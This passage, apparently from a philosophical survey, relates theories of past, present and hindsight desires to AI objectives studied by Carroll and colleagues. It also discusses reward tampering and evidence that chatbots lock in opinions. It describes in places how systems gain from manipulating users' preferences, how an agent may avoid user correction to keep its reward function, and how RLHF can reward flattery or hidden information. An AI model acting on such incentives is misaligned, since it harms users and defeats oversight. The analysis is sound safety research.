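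He also argues that she is obliged to. On his principle, someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves must give their preferences some weight, and more weight if they sacrificed more. To prevent people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he stipulates that an act is a sacrifice only if the person doing it neither expects nor aims at repayment. This is awkward in Blandine's case, because if she spent her evenings practising in order to become a musician, she seems to have been aiming at a return, and the practice creates no obligation. Practising so that she could later choose freely does create one, but a self who wanted her to choose freely has less to complain of when she chooses physics.

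### Weights for past, present and future selves

Pettigrew makes room for such considerations by treating a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Her present self decides on the group's behalf. Each self has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much that self values it. To evaluate an act, the present self takes a weighted average of these numbers for each outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results:

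V(a) = Σₛ P(s, given a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of her selves, and the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The weights may vary between outcomes. She uses only her present probabilities, because rational present beliefs already reflect what she learned earlier. Values do not incorporate one another in this way, so a self whose values she left out would have a complaint.

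The rule requires a common scale for comparing the values of different selves, and some philosophers deny that one exists. Pettigrew also concedes that the rule's results can depend on how much detail one uses to describe the outcomes. He proposes using enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about.

His example of Aneri shows how much depends on the weights. She can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which does not. But police training tends to change people's values to suit the work, so if she joins the police she will come to rate that life very highly. With one past, one present and one future self, Pettigrew uses these numbers:

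| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each row uses the values Aneri would have if she chose that career, so the 18 is the value she would place on police work after becoming an officer. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. If all three selves count equally, joining the police scores (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, and she should join. If her future self has weight w and the other two share the rest, joining scores 2 + 16w, which exceeds 6 only when w is more than a quarter. At a weight of one fifth, joining scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

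Past desires can decide a case in the same way. Suppose Blandine's past self rates the band 10 and physics 4, while her present and future selves rate the band 2 and physics 8. The band wins only if her past self gets more than half the total weight. If she had one self for each year, all weighted equally, the band would be unlikely to win at eighteen, when most of her life lies ahead of her. But at seventy, after fifty years as a musician, her past selves would easily outnumber her present and future selves, as they do in Parfit's Venice case.

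Pettigrew does not think that rationality fixes the weights. He finds few absolute constraints on them, and those are closer to moral requirements. He offers considerations that a person might use, all based on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about selves we are more strongly connected to. Past sacrifices are one such connection. Shared memories and beliefs are another, and they usually favour selves near in time.

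Pettigrew adds shared values because equal weights lead to conclusions he calls unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others. If Aneri's later self rated police work above 14, she should join the police under equal weights, however little her present self thought of it. With the same weights and numbers, someone who could either reduce the oppression in her society or learn to value it should learn to value it. Pettigrew suggests that a person may give less weight to a self whose relevant values are far from her present ones. As a police officer, Aneri would give 18 to a life that she now rates at 2, so the weight of that later self might well fall below a quarter.

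Whether this works depends on how quickly the weight falls. For Aneri to choose conservation, her future self's weight must be at most 4 / (k − 2), where k is the score that self gives to police work. That is a quarter when k is 18, but only a tenth when k is 42. If the weight falls more slowly than this, a sufficiently enthusiastic future self still determines her choice. Pettigrew says that distance and enthusiasm should balance, but he does not specify the rate needed to balance them.

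Weights based on connection also change as the person moves through life, so she may prefer one plan this year and a competing one next year without having learned anything new. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that someone else could exploit such reversals to leave her worse off, and that this makes her irrational. Pettigrew accepts that she is exploitable but denies that this makes her irrational. His proposal counts desires from every time, but it is not temporally neutral, because each self's weight depends on its relation to the self who is deciding.

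### What an optimizer would gain

None of these philosophers works out what a machine would do if its designers told it to satisfy a person's desires from all times equally. The derivation below applies this neutral rule to Bob. His natural self gives 10 to doing nothing and −100 to a conspiracy video, while his conspiracy-theorist self gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to the video.

Suppose that the system controls ten steps, and that Bob has already lived through P steps in his natural state. The system scores each of its ten steps by the average of all the standards that Bob has had or will have, taking one standard from the start of every past and future step. If it does nothing, all these standards are natural Bob's, and the total is 100. If it shows videos throughout, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start of nine of its steps. Those nine standards give each video 100, and the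 other P + 1 give it −100. The total is

10 × (800 − 100P) / (P + 10).

If Bob has no past steps, converting him scores 800, so the system does it. With six past steps the score is 125, which is still higher than the score for doing nothing. With seven it is about 59, which is lower, so the system leaves him alone. Any mixture of videos and inaction scores less than the better of these two policies. Bob's past restrains the system because it is the only part of the calculation the system cannot change.

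The protection weakens as the system's horizon lengthens. If the system controls a hundred steps, Bob needs more than eighty past steps to be safe. A system that serves an elderly person for a few months therefore can gain little by changing her desires, but one that serves a child into adulthood can gain a lot, and the neutral rule gives it an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define the term.

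Any desires the system induces will later count as past desires. Suppose Bob had no earlier history and the system has shown him videos for ten steps. A friend then permanently frees him from the conspiracy theories, so no video can change him again. The system plans ten more steps. Over the twenty steps, Bob has his natural standards at eleven and the conspiracy theorist's at nine. Showing ten more videos would score −100 and doing nothing would score −395, because the conspiracy theorist objects to inaction ten times as strongly as natural Bob approves of it. The system would keep showing videos to a man who does not want them and never will again, because the standards it induced in him outweigh his own.

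Adding up strength and years, as in Ruth's case, creates the same incentives. If a system had kept her from losing her desire for rock, the desire would have lasted until she died at eighty, and rock at her party would have been worth 420 points instead of 240. The system therefore gains from lock-in, which means keeping a person's preferences fixed at an earlier state. It could gain more securely by choosing the desire itself, for example by teaching the ten-year-old to want a particular recording at her fiftieth birthday, one that it can always play without difficulty. If she kept the desire until fifty, playing the recording would be worth 240 points whether or not she still cared. Teaching her the desire at forty-five would make the recording worth only 30 points by her birthday, so the system does better by starting early and choosing desires that last and are easy to fulfil.

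Conditional desires limit these gains, since they stop counting when the person drops them. But a system that can influence what Ruth wants can presumably also influence whether she wants it unconditionally. Designers could instead exclude every desire the system produced, if they could distinguish those from the ones she would have developed anyway.

Pettigrew's weights would reduce the gain from a sudden conversion, because a self with very different values would count for little. They protect less against gradual change. A system that decides afresh each week compares Ruth's future selves with the Ruth of that week. If it shifts her values only slightly each time, each next self is close enough to the current one to keep nearly full weight. After several years, she could still end up as far from her original values as a sudden conversion would have taken her.

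## The view that present desires decide

Pettigrew asks the self who makes a decision to weigh all of a person's selves against one another. On a simpler view, only the deciding self's desires count, so she does not need to weigh the others. Parfit calls this the present-aim theory. It holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on her aims at the time she acts. Because the theory is about reasons, someone can accept it and still think that a person will sometimes make her life worse by acting on her present aims.

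A present desire can be about any time and any person, so the theory does not recommend living for the moment. On Monday, Alice's wish to eat salad on Friday is one of her present aims. While Parfit is still on the train, his wish that the stranger succeed is one of his. The desire for a burger that Alice will have on Friday gives her no reason on Monday unless she already cares about what she will want on Friday. Most people do care about their future desires, so the theory gives them a reason to provide for those desires.

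Parfit distinguishes three versions of this view. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires as they are. On the deliberative version, the desires that count are those she would have now if she knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Suppose that a frightening phone call makes Alice want to give up on her health. This wish counts fully on the instrumental version while it lasts, but on the deliberative version it counts only if she would still have it after thinking calmly.

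Parfit defends the critical version, on which some desires give no reason for action however carefully the person has deliberated. He imagines a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. He has made no factual mistake, but Parfit thinks his pattern of concern is irrational. On the critical version, rationality may also require certain desires, such as some concern for one's own future. If it required an overriding and equal concern for every part of one's own life, the critical version would have the same implications as the theory Parfit most wants to replace.

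### Relative to persons but neutral between times

That rival is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself over her whole life. Only benefits to her count, and they count equally whenever in her life they come. Parfit argues that this combination is unstable. He develops a point made by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that if egoists can ask why they should sacrifice their own happiness to someone else's, one can equally ask them why they should sacrifice a present pleasure to a greater one in the future.

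If someone asks Ruth, at thirty, to give up a holiday so that a stranger can have a much better one, she can refuse under the self-interest theory because the benefit would be his. Her financial adviser, who accepts the same theory, then asks her to give up the holiday so that she can have a much better one at eighty. Ruth can refuse in the same way, because that benefit would come later and she is deciding now. The adviser has to explain why it matters who gets the benefit but not when they get it.

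The adviser might say that reasons apply across time, so the reason Ruth will have at eighty is already a reason for her at thirty. Nagel argued for something like this. But a moralist can equally say that reasons apply across people, so the stranger's reason is also a reason for Ruth. Parfit concludes that two positions are consistent. Reasons may depend on both who is acting and when, as in the present-aim theory, or on neither, as in a morality of equal concern for everyone.

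A defender of the self-interest theory can reply that Ruth is compensated if she gives up the holiday for her own old age, whereas nobody repays her for what she gives the stranger. Parfit responds that, on his account of personal identity, what matters between a person now and a person later is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character. This connection comes in degrees. Ruth at eighty may share little of it with Ruth at thirty, so the compensation would go to someone only loosely connected to the woman who made the sacrifice. Anyone who thinks a person is simply the same person throughout her life will reject this response and keep the compensation argument.

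Someone who accepts the whole argument has learned only that the middle position needs a better defence. It supports the present-aim theory and impartial morality equally, so Parfit needs further grounds to choose between them, such as his case of the young man who cannot give equal weight to values he thinks worthless.

### The Russian nobleman

The best support for letting present aims govern the future comes from a story Parfit tells elsewhere in his book, when discussing promises. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals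 are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does change his mind, and he asks her to release him.

Parfit finds the young man's plea natural, and thinks his wife could plausibly believe that giving in would betray the man she married. He compares her with someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes, even if the friend begs for them. This person can refuse without supposing that the friend has become someone else, because addiction clouds the friend's judgement. But nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgement, and we normally think that a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. If his wife still believes she must refuse, Parfit suggests, she must think of the promise as one she made to an earlier self, for whom her husband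 can no longer speak.

The young man has a better claim to bind the future than Ruth's taste for rock gave her. He foresaw the change, judged in advance that it would be a loss, and cared about his ideals more than anything else in his life. But the present-aim theory alone does not settle the matter in his favor, because it gives him a reason to sign the document at twenty-five and a reason to try to have it revoked at fifty. To conclude that his wife should refuse, one has to add that aims can keep their authority after the person has lost them.

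Reversing the story is one way to test this addition. Suppose the heir believes his family must keep its land. He fears that he will one day become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estates away. In middle age, after much reading and thought, he becomes one. He foresaw the change and condemned it beforehand, just as Parfit's Russian did. But many people who admire the wife's refusal in the original story would want her to consent in this one. They are judging by the merit of the ideals, or by the peasants' need for land, and when he held each desire matters little to their judgment. A consistent defender of binding has to approve of both refusals, and to accept that a man may tie himself for life to aims that he will later have good reason to be ashamed of.

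### When a craving outranks a lasting wish

The main objection to the present-aim theory concerns shorter-lived desires. Suppose Alice has wanted to be healthy for years, with strength 6. At seven o'clock on Friday she wants a burger with strength 8, and the craving will last twenty minutes. On the instrumental version, only the current strength of her desires matters, not how long she has had them or will keep them, so she has most reason to order the burger even though she will regret it by half past seven.

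On the deliberative version, Alice's hunger might count as a distorting influence, but she may know all the facts about burgers, think clearly, and still want one. If every craving were a distortion, nobody would have much reason to eat anything for pleasure. The critical version can handle the case better by holding that rationality requires Alice to care about her health next year. But the more concern for other times it requires, the more closely it resembles the self-interest theory.

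Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose that on each of thirty evenings, Alice assigns a value of 8 to having a burger that evening and a value of 1 to each evening that month on which she has salad. She orders the burger every evening, because it adds 8 and the salad would add only 1. On any given evening, she values a month of thirty burgers at 8 and a month of thirty salads at 30. She therefore prefers the month of salads on every evening, but by acting on her preferences each time, she ends up with the month of burgers.

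On the first evening, Alice would therefore have reason to accept a device that bound her for the whole month, although she would prefer one that started the next day. The theory gives her a reason to want an assistant that refuses her later requests, which is what Alice asked for in the original example. The Russian had a similar reason to want a wife who would refuse his later requests.

An assistant that always served such requests would have the opposite fault. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire theories of well-being, describes what follows if people judge every change in their desires by the desires they had beforehand. Someone who desires a thing tends to bring it about, so losing the desire makes the thing less likely. Judged by that desire, losing it is therefore bad, and almost any change of desire looks irrational. It would follow that we should never have given up our childhood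 desires. There are exceptions. A desire conditional on its own survival gives no reason to prevent its loss, and a child who wants to grow up like her older sister has a present desire that favours change. But the conclusion holds for ordinary unconditional desires, and few people can accept it.

### Scoring every step by the first reward function

The corresponding AI objective judges everything by the standard the person has when the system starts. Carroll and colleagues call it the initial-reward objective. In their model, in which θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the first step, the best policy is the one that maximizes

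E[ R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

Her state of mind may later change to θ₁, θ₂ and so on, but the sum does not include the reward functions for these later states. An AI system therefore cannot raise its score by giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy. It thus seems to have no incentive to influence her at all, which is the main attraction of the objective.

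Designers can adopt the initial-reward objective without meaning to. In a common approach to AI alignment, developers collect judgements from people, fit a reward function to them, and then train a system to maximize that function over long interactions. Carroll and colleagues interpret one form of this approach as the initial-reward objective, because the reward function describes people as they were when they gave the judgements. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose makers learn a user's preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging these patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

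Bob's case shows how this leads to lock-in. If he is in his natural state when the system starts, it leaves him alone, and the objective looks sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him videos at every step. If he later recovers by chance and wants the videos to stop, the sum still contains only his old scores, so the system shows him another video, which turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. His relapse is a by-product, because the system scores points only for showing the videos. The term "lock-in" comes from discussions of advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to a single person.

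A robot may also prevent preferences from changing in order to get a higher score. The researchers imagine a robot and a person playing *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Apart from the score, the player initially cares only about delivering finished soups, but each onion she puts into a pot moves her preferences halfway towards enjoying onions. Once she had added one, she would want to add more, and would spend less time on the soups that earn the robot its extra points. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has a reason to keep her away from the pots, and would block her even when adding an onion would improve the team's score. The robot's objective leaves out her later preferences, but they still affect its score by changing what she does.

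### The poet's assistant

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also drive her away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the poet. In their version, Derek still wants to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

The best policy by ambitious Derek's standard is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. This policy replaces the preferences it serves with different ones. The assistant does not benefit from Derek's misery, but it cannot get him the life he asked for without making him miserable.

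In another of the researchers' examples, which they call less plausible, the assistant satisfies a person's original desire by changing it. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This outcome scores 0 by his original standard, up from −1, but −5 by the standard he holds once he is anxious.

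Derek the poet gives his life −10 at every step, or about −1,000 over a hundred steps, yet the result still counts as a success under the initial-reward objective. Even if he gave it −10,000 a step, the best policy under this objective would be the same, because the objective ignores the later Derek's scores. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that the objective can be arbitrarily bad from the point of view of the person who has to live with the result.

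Someone who sides with the young Russian might reply that Derek knew what he was asking for. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so nobody has cheated him. The reply has some force, since people do choose hard lives for the sake of something they value. But Derek no longer values what he chose. If a friend had talked him into becoming a poet and kept encouraging him through years of unhappiness, we would expect the friend at some point to ask him what he wanted now.

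### Asking again

Carroll and colleagues argue that relearning a person's preferences from time to time may not solve the problem, because a person whom the system has locked in may sincerely ask to stay as he is. If the system's makers ask Bob while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants more videos.

How often the system's makers ask Bob about his preferences can greatly affect how long it takes to free him. Suppose, for illustration, that the videos have a one per cent chance of failing to hold him at each step, and that after each failure the system wins him back at the next step. If the makers ask every hundred steps, each attempt has only about a one per cent chance of finding him in his natural state, so on average they will need about a hundred attempts, or ten thousand steps, before the system learns to leave him alone. If they ask at every step, they will free him at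 his first recovery, after a hundred steps on average. But if the videos never fail, changing how often they ask makes no difference.

A system that checks a person's preferences at every step is closer to the present-aim theory than one that checks only once. It plans ahead by her current preferences, takes one action, and then plans again by whatever she prefers next. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, such a system would keep showing videos to Bob the conspiracy theorist but stop once he recovers. It would encourage Derek while he is ambitious and leave him alone once he is unhappy. If his ambition returned whenever he gave up poetry, the system would push him back into poetry each time.

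### How an agent treats a foreseen change in its own goals

Alignment researchers had already studied this kind of planning for a different purpose, to stop an AI system from tampering with its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents whose reward function is software that users can correct and that the agent may be able to alter. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will receive, so it may gain by rewriting the software to give higher ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that an agent should instead evaluate its possible futures with the reward function it has when it plans. At step k, such an agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t, where S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_k is the reward function at step k. An ordinary agent's sum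 uses Θ_t, the reward function at each later step.

This rule does not settle what the agent should do about a change it can foresee. When its reward function changes, it will start to pursue something else, and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. One takes into account that its later actions will follow the new function. Those actions will be mistakes by its present standard, so it has a reason to prevent the change. They show that, under three assumptions, the only motive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The other kind plans as if its current function would govern all its future actions. A change makes no difference to its plans, so it has no motive to prevent the change or bring it about.

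In a small grid world, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its makers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes it so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, and collects both. An agent that plans for a possible correction by the user avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores this possibility does not avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds, as its makers intended.

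The agent that avoids the user resembles the young Russian, who foresaw that his desires would change and took precautions. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. The function in the grid world starts out wrong, so the example favours letting the user change it. If the function were correct and the user careless, avoiding the user would look wise.

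According to Carroll and colleagues, their system that plans afresh at every step is essentially the same as the agent that ignores foreseen changes. Such a system would have no motive to influence its user if, as Everitt and colleagues assume, the reward function were private, meaning that it could not directly affect the state of the world. This assumption is plausible for a program inside a machine that nobody else reads, but not for a person's preferences, because she acts on them. If Alice stops caring about her health, she will fill the fridge with different food, and an assistant planning by her January standard can expect this and try to prevent it.

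### Evidence that chatbots harden opinions

Opinions could also become fixed without any system planning it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn opinions from what people write, repeat them to users, and later learn from those users' messages. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs or values has become dominant across a whole population and the alternatives have faded. They test the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

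In the model, one chatbot and N − 1 users are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and adjusts her estimate towards the chatbot's, discounting it by a factor λ₂. The chatbot forms its estimate by combining those of the users, discounted by λ₁. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, though its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The chatbot then updates on their overconfident estimates. Each round trip multiplies the existing confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is at most 1, new measurements prevail and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence in early errors grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With a hundred users, discount factors just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

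Qiu and colleagues add that people may place less trust in a source that pools a larger group, so having many users doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything a language model can work out independently of its users. Because the model concerns a question with a right answer, it applies to desires only so far as people treat a chatbot's view of what is worth wanting as evidence.

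In the simulation, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play a hundred people and an authority they consult. Each simulated person started with an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority announced a summary of everyone's opinions, and the others revised theirs according to how much they were instructed to trust it. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.9 or 0.1. But the study had no human participants, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

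The data on real users come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. OpenAI has long since replaced these models. Qiu and colleagues discarded 97,809 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and concentrated on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

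They first looked for a steady decline. Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches for which they had data. For one of the three, a version of GPT-3.5, most of the other measures gave no clear result, and one pointed the other way. Finally, they followed the most active one per cent of users individually, allowing for date, language and other factors. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

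This is weak evidence for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call it preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity drops when a new version arrives. A new version may, for example, be better at some tasks and so attract different questions. The measure also tracks which subjects people write about, and somebody who raises fewer subjects may be just as ready to change her mind about each one. To test whether a chatbot hardens its users' opinions, researchers would need to vary its replies at random and follow the same people over time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output could let people outside the AI companies run such an experiment.

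## The view that the later verdict decides

By half past seven on Friday, Alice regrets the burger she wanted at seven. If cravings make present desires a poor guide, we could ask her later instead. On this view, the best choice is the one a person will endorse in hindsight. By then she knows how it turned out, the craving has passed, and she may have thought about it more. Carroll and colleagues justify one of their AI objectives in a similar way, arguing that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time.

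People reason this way about their own choices. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. Someone choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paid job that leaves time for her family may reason the same way, by imagining how she will feel about each. Harman thinks this reasoning is often good, but she is puzzled that it also seems to support some bad choices.

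### When being glad is a poor reason

Some of the failures are easy to explain. A drug might warp a person's view of the world so that she makes terrible choices and is happy with them. Misleading evidence might convince an explorer, wrongly, that her expedition was worth the expense. Harman sets these cases aside because the later verdict is unreasonable in the first and rests on false information in the second.

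In Harman's harder cases, the later verdict is reasonable and well informed. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a child. She knows that this would make it much harder to get a good education, but also that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks it is clear that the girl should wait. Yet if she has the child, she will later reasonably prefer that he exists, even if she recognizes that things would have gone better overall had she waited.

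Harman's other main case is more contested. The parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and grow up in the hearing world. If they decline, he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose character owes much to deaf culture. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone quite different. Harman thinks this later preference would be reasonable but gives them no reason to decline the implant now.

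The girl's reasoning would be good if the principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires were true. Under this principle, a person who reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse placed to judge then, should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs, because a later self who is at least as well informed can be treated as an expert. Harman replies that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom one loves and what kind of person one has become. The mother's love for her son makes her preference reasonable, but the girl deciding whether to conceive does not love him yet.

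A simpler explanation would be that the girl will also be glad if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, so her future gladness cannot favour either choice. Harman thinks this is only part of the mistake, because when we would be glad either way, we usually conclude that both options are reasonable, and having a child at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad the person would be doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely make ends meet and knows that a fifth child would make her whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, because she will love the child, but if she doesn't, she will be glad only in the milder way that people are glad of having been prudent.

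Harman acknowledges that her claim about the implant is controversial, and some deaf adults reject it. Her argument against Reflection for Desires does not need the claim, since the girl's case is already a counterexample. But she needs it to show that it can be reasonable to prefer an outcome that is worse in every way one should care about. The girl's case cannot show this, because the outcome she prefers as a mother is at least better for the child she has.

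Harman's most relevant case for Alice and Bob does not involve love for anyone. In peacetime, someone is considering joining the Army Reserves. He does not mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. The army would make him tough and respectful, and he would come to value these changes. Harman thinks his later approval is not a good reason to join, though she admits this is less obvious than in her other cases. A critic could say that she has refuted the principle only for preferences that depend on love. She replies that if the general principle is false, nobody has any reason to believe a restricted version. This reply is too quick, because a later self may still know more about a job or a diet than an earlier one. But the recruit would acquire a taste for army life along with his knowledge of it, and we could not tell from his approval how much was due to each.

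Harman thinks future gladness about a choice is usually evidence that the choice is right. If she works on her paper, for example, things will go better, which is both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is not good evidence if she knows that it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Desire theorists cannot simply adopt this account because, as Harman observes, they hold that having satisfied desires afterwards helps make a choice right. This makes it harder for them to dismiss satisfied desires that the choice itself produced.

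### Interventions that create their own approval

The same difficulty arises when someone else does the choosing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) explains that this test depends on what the person would say after the nudge if she had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought.

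In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself objected that this test often goes wrong when a nudge leads to a transformative experience. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul 2021) describes such experiences as changing what we care about in ways we cannot fully anticipate. Pettigrew illustrates the objection with a man who prefers to remain childless because he values his friendships, volunteering and the money he can give to causes. The government nudges him into adopting a child. He forms a bond with the child, his preferences reverse, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, although the government has replaced the aims it was supposed to help him achieve.

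Even an intervention that doesn't transform someone's life can cause this problem. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health scheme automatically enrols her in its cheapest and least comprehensive plan. She prefers this plan and has no interest in switching. If the default produced her preference, her contentment is poor evidence that it was the right default, because a different one might have left her just as content. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. They think welfare-based criteria may settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the alternatives can be compared.

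Asking the person both before and after the nudge would protect the childless man. Pettigrew considers this change and argues that it is still not enough, citing the kind of case Bykvist describes. Another drawback is that the trainer would have to leave Diana on the couch whenever she was tired, even if she would later be glad of the exercise.

One could reply that the test asks what Diana would say if she were free of irrational influences, and that tiredness is one of them. But then someone has to decide which influences are irrational, and Pettigrew shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose a nudge leads someone to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200, and he cares much less about his life in retirement than about his life now. Whether he would approve depends on whether the test counts that attitude as irrational and removes it. If the later verdict is idealized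 in this way, the person's judgement doesn't settle the matter alone.

### Scoring everything by the last state of mind

The AI version of this view is the final-reward objective. The system waits until the end of the interaction and scores every step, including the earliest, by the standard the person has then. If θ_H is her state of mind after the last of H steps, the best policy is the one that maximizes

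E[ R_{θ_H}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ_H}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

This differs from the initial-reward objective only in using θ_H instead of θ₀. But unlike θ₀, which was fixed before the system started, θ_H is the standard the person will have at the end, and the system can change it. Carroll and colleagues call the result a "carte blanche for influence incentives", because the person's earlier standards do not count at all.

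In Bob's case, the incentive exists even if the system acts only once. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the system can either do nothing or show him one conspiracy video.

| Action | Bob's standard before the step | Bob's standard after the step | Final-reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show the video | −100 | 100 | 100 |

The system shows the video. Natural Bob's objection, the −100, does not enter the score because natural Bob is gone when the scoring happens. If he objected a thousand times as strongly, the system would still show the video. Over ten steps, every video earns 100 points, including the first, which Bob did not want when he saw it.

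The objective also gives a system little reason to treat people well along the way if it can secure their approval at the end. Suppose that on the last step it could put Bob into a mood in which he would give 100 to every step, whatever had happened. It would then get the maximum score of 1,000 however it had treated him during the first nine steps. Inducing this mood is the AI counterpart of giving someone Harman's drug. Brandt doubted that a deathbed wish should decide even without supposing that anyone could arrange the wish.

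The objective gives a more attractive answer in Diana's case, which has the same numbers. It recommends nudging her off the couch, and many people would agree. Derek's case also shows the appeal of hindsight. If he becomes a poet and is still one at the end, the objective counts his misery against the assistant that pushed him into it, while the initial-reward objective does not.

The designers could try to repair this view by collecting the verdict only after the system has left the person alone for a while. If they forced the system to do nothing on the last step, Bob would be back in his natural state when he judged the earlier steps, so each video would lose the system 100 points and it would show none. But Diana's energy also fades when the trainer stops, so she would be tired when she judged the nudges, and the system would give her none. The pause also doesn't help with lasting changes.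 If the assistant has permanently soothed Alice's worries about her health, she will approve of the soothing however long the designers wait.

### Ratings of finished answers

Developers of language models commonly show people finished answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers of that kind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard version of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), resembles the final-reward objective, because the person judges an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed her mind, her rating reflects her new view. Without special precautions, training could therefore reward a model for winning her approval by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information.

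The resemblance is loose, and Carroll and colleagues caution that all their comparisons of training methods to objectives rely on simplifications. They also list RLHF as an example of the myopic objective, which scores only the next step, by the person's state of mind before it. On a single step, the two objectives can favor opposite actions. The myopic objective uses the second column of Bob's table, under which the system should do nothing, while the final-reward objective uses the third, under which it should show the video. Which objective RLHF resembles more closely therefore depends on whether raters judge an answer by the standards they had before reading it or by the standards they have afterward. These are probably much the same most of the time, since reading one answer seldom changes what a person wants.

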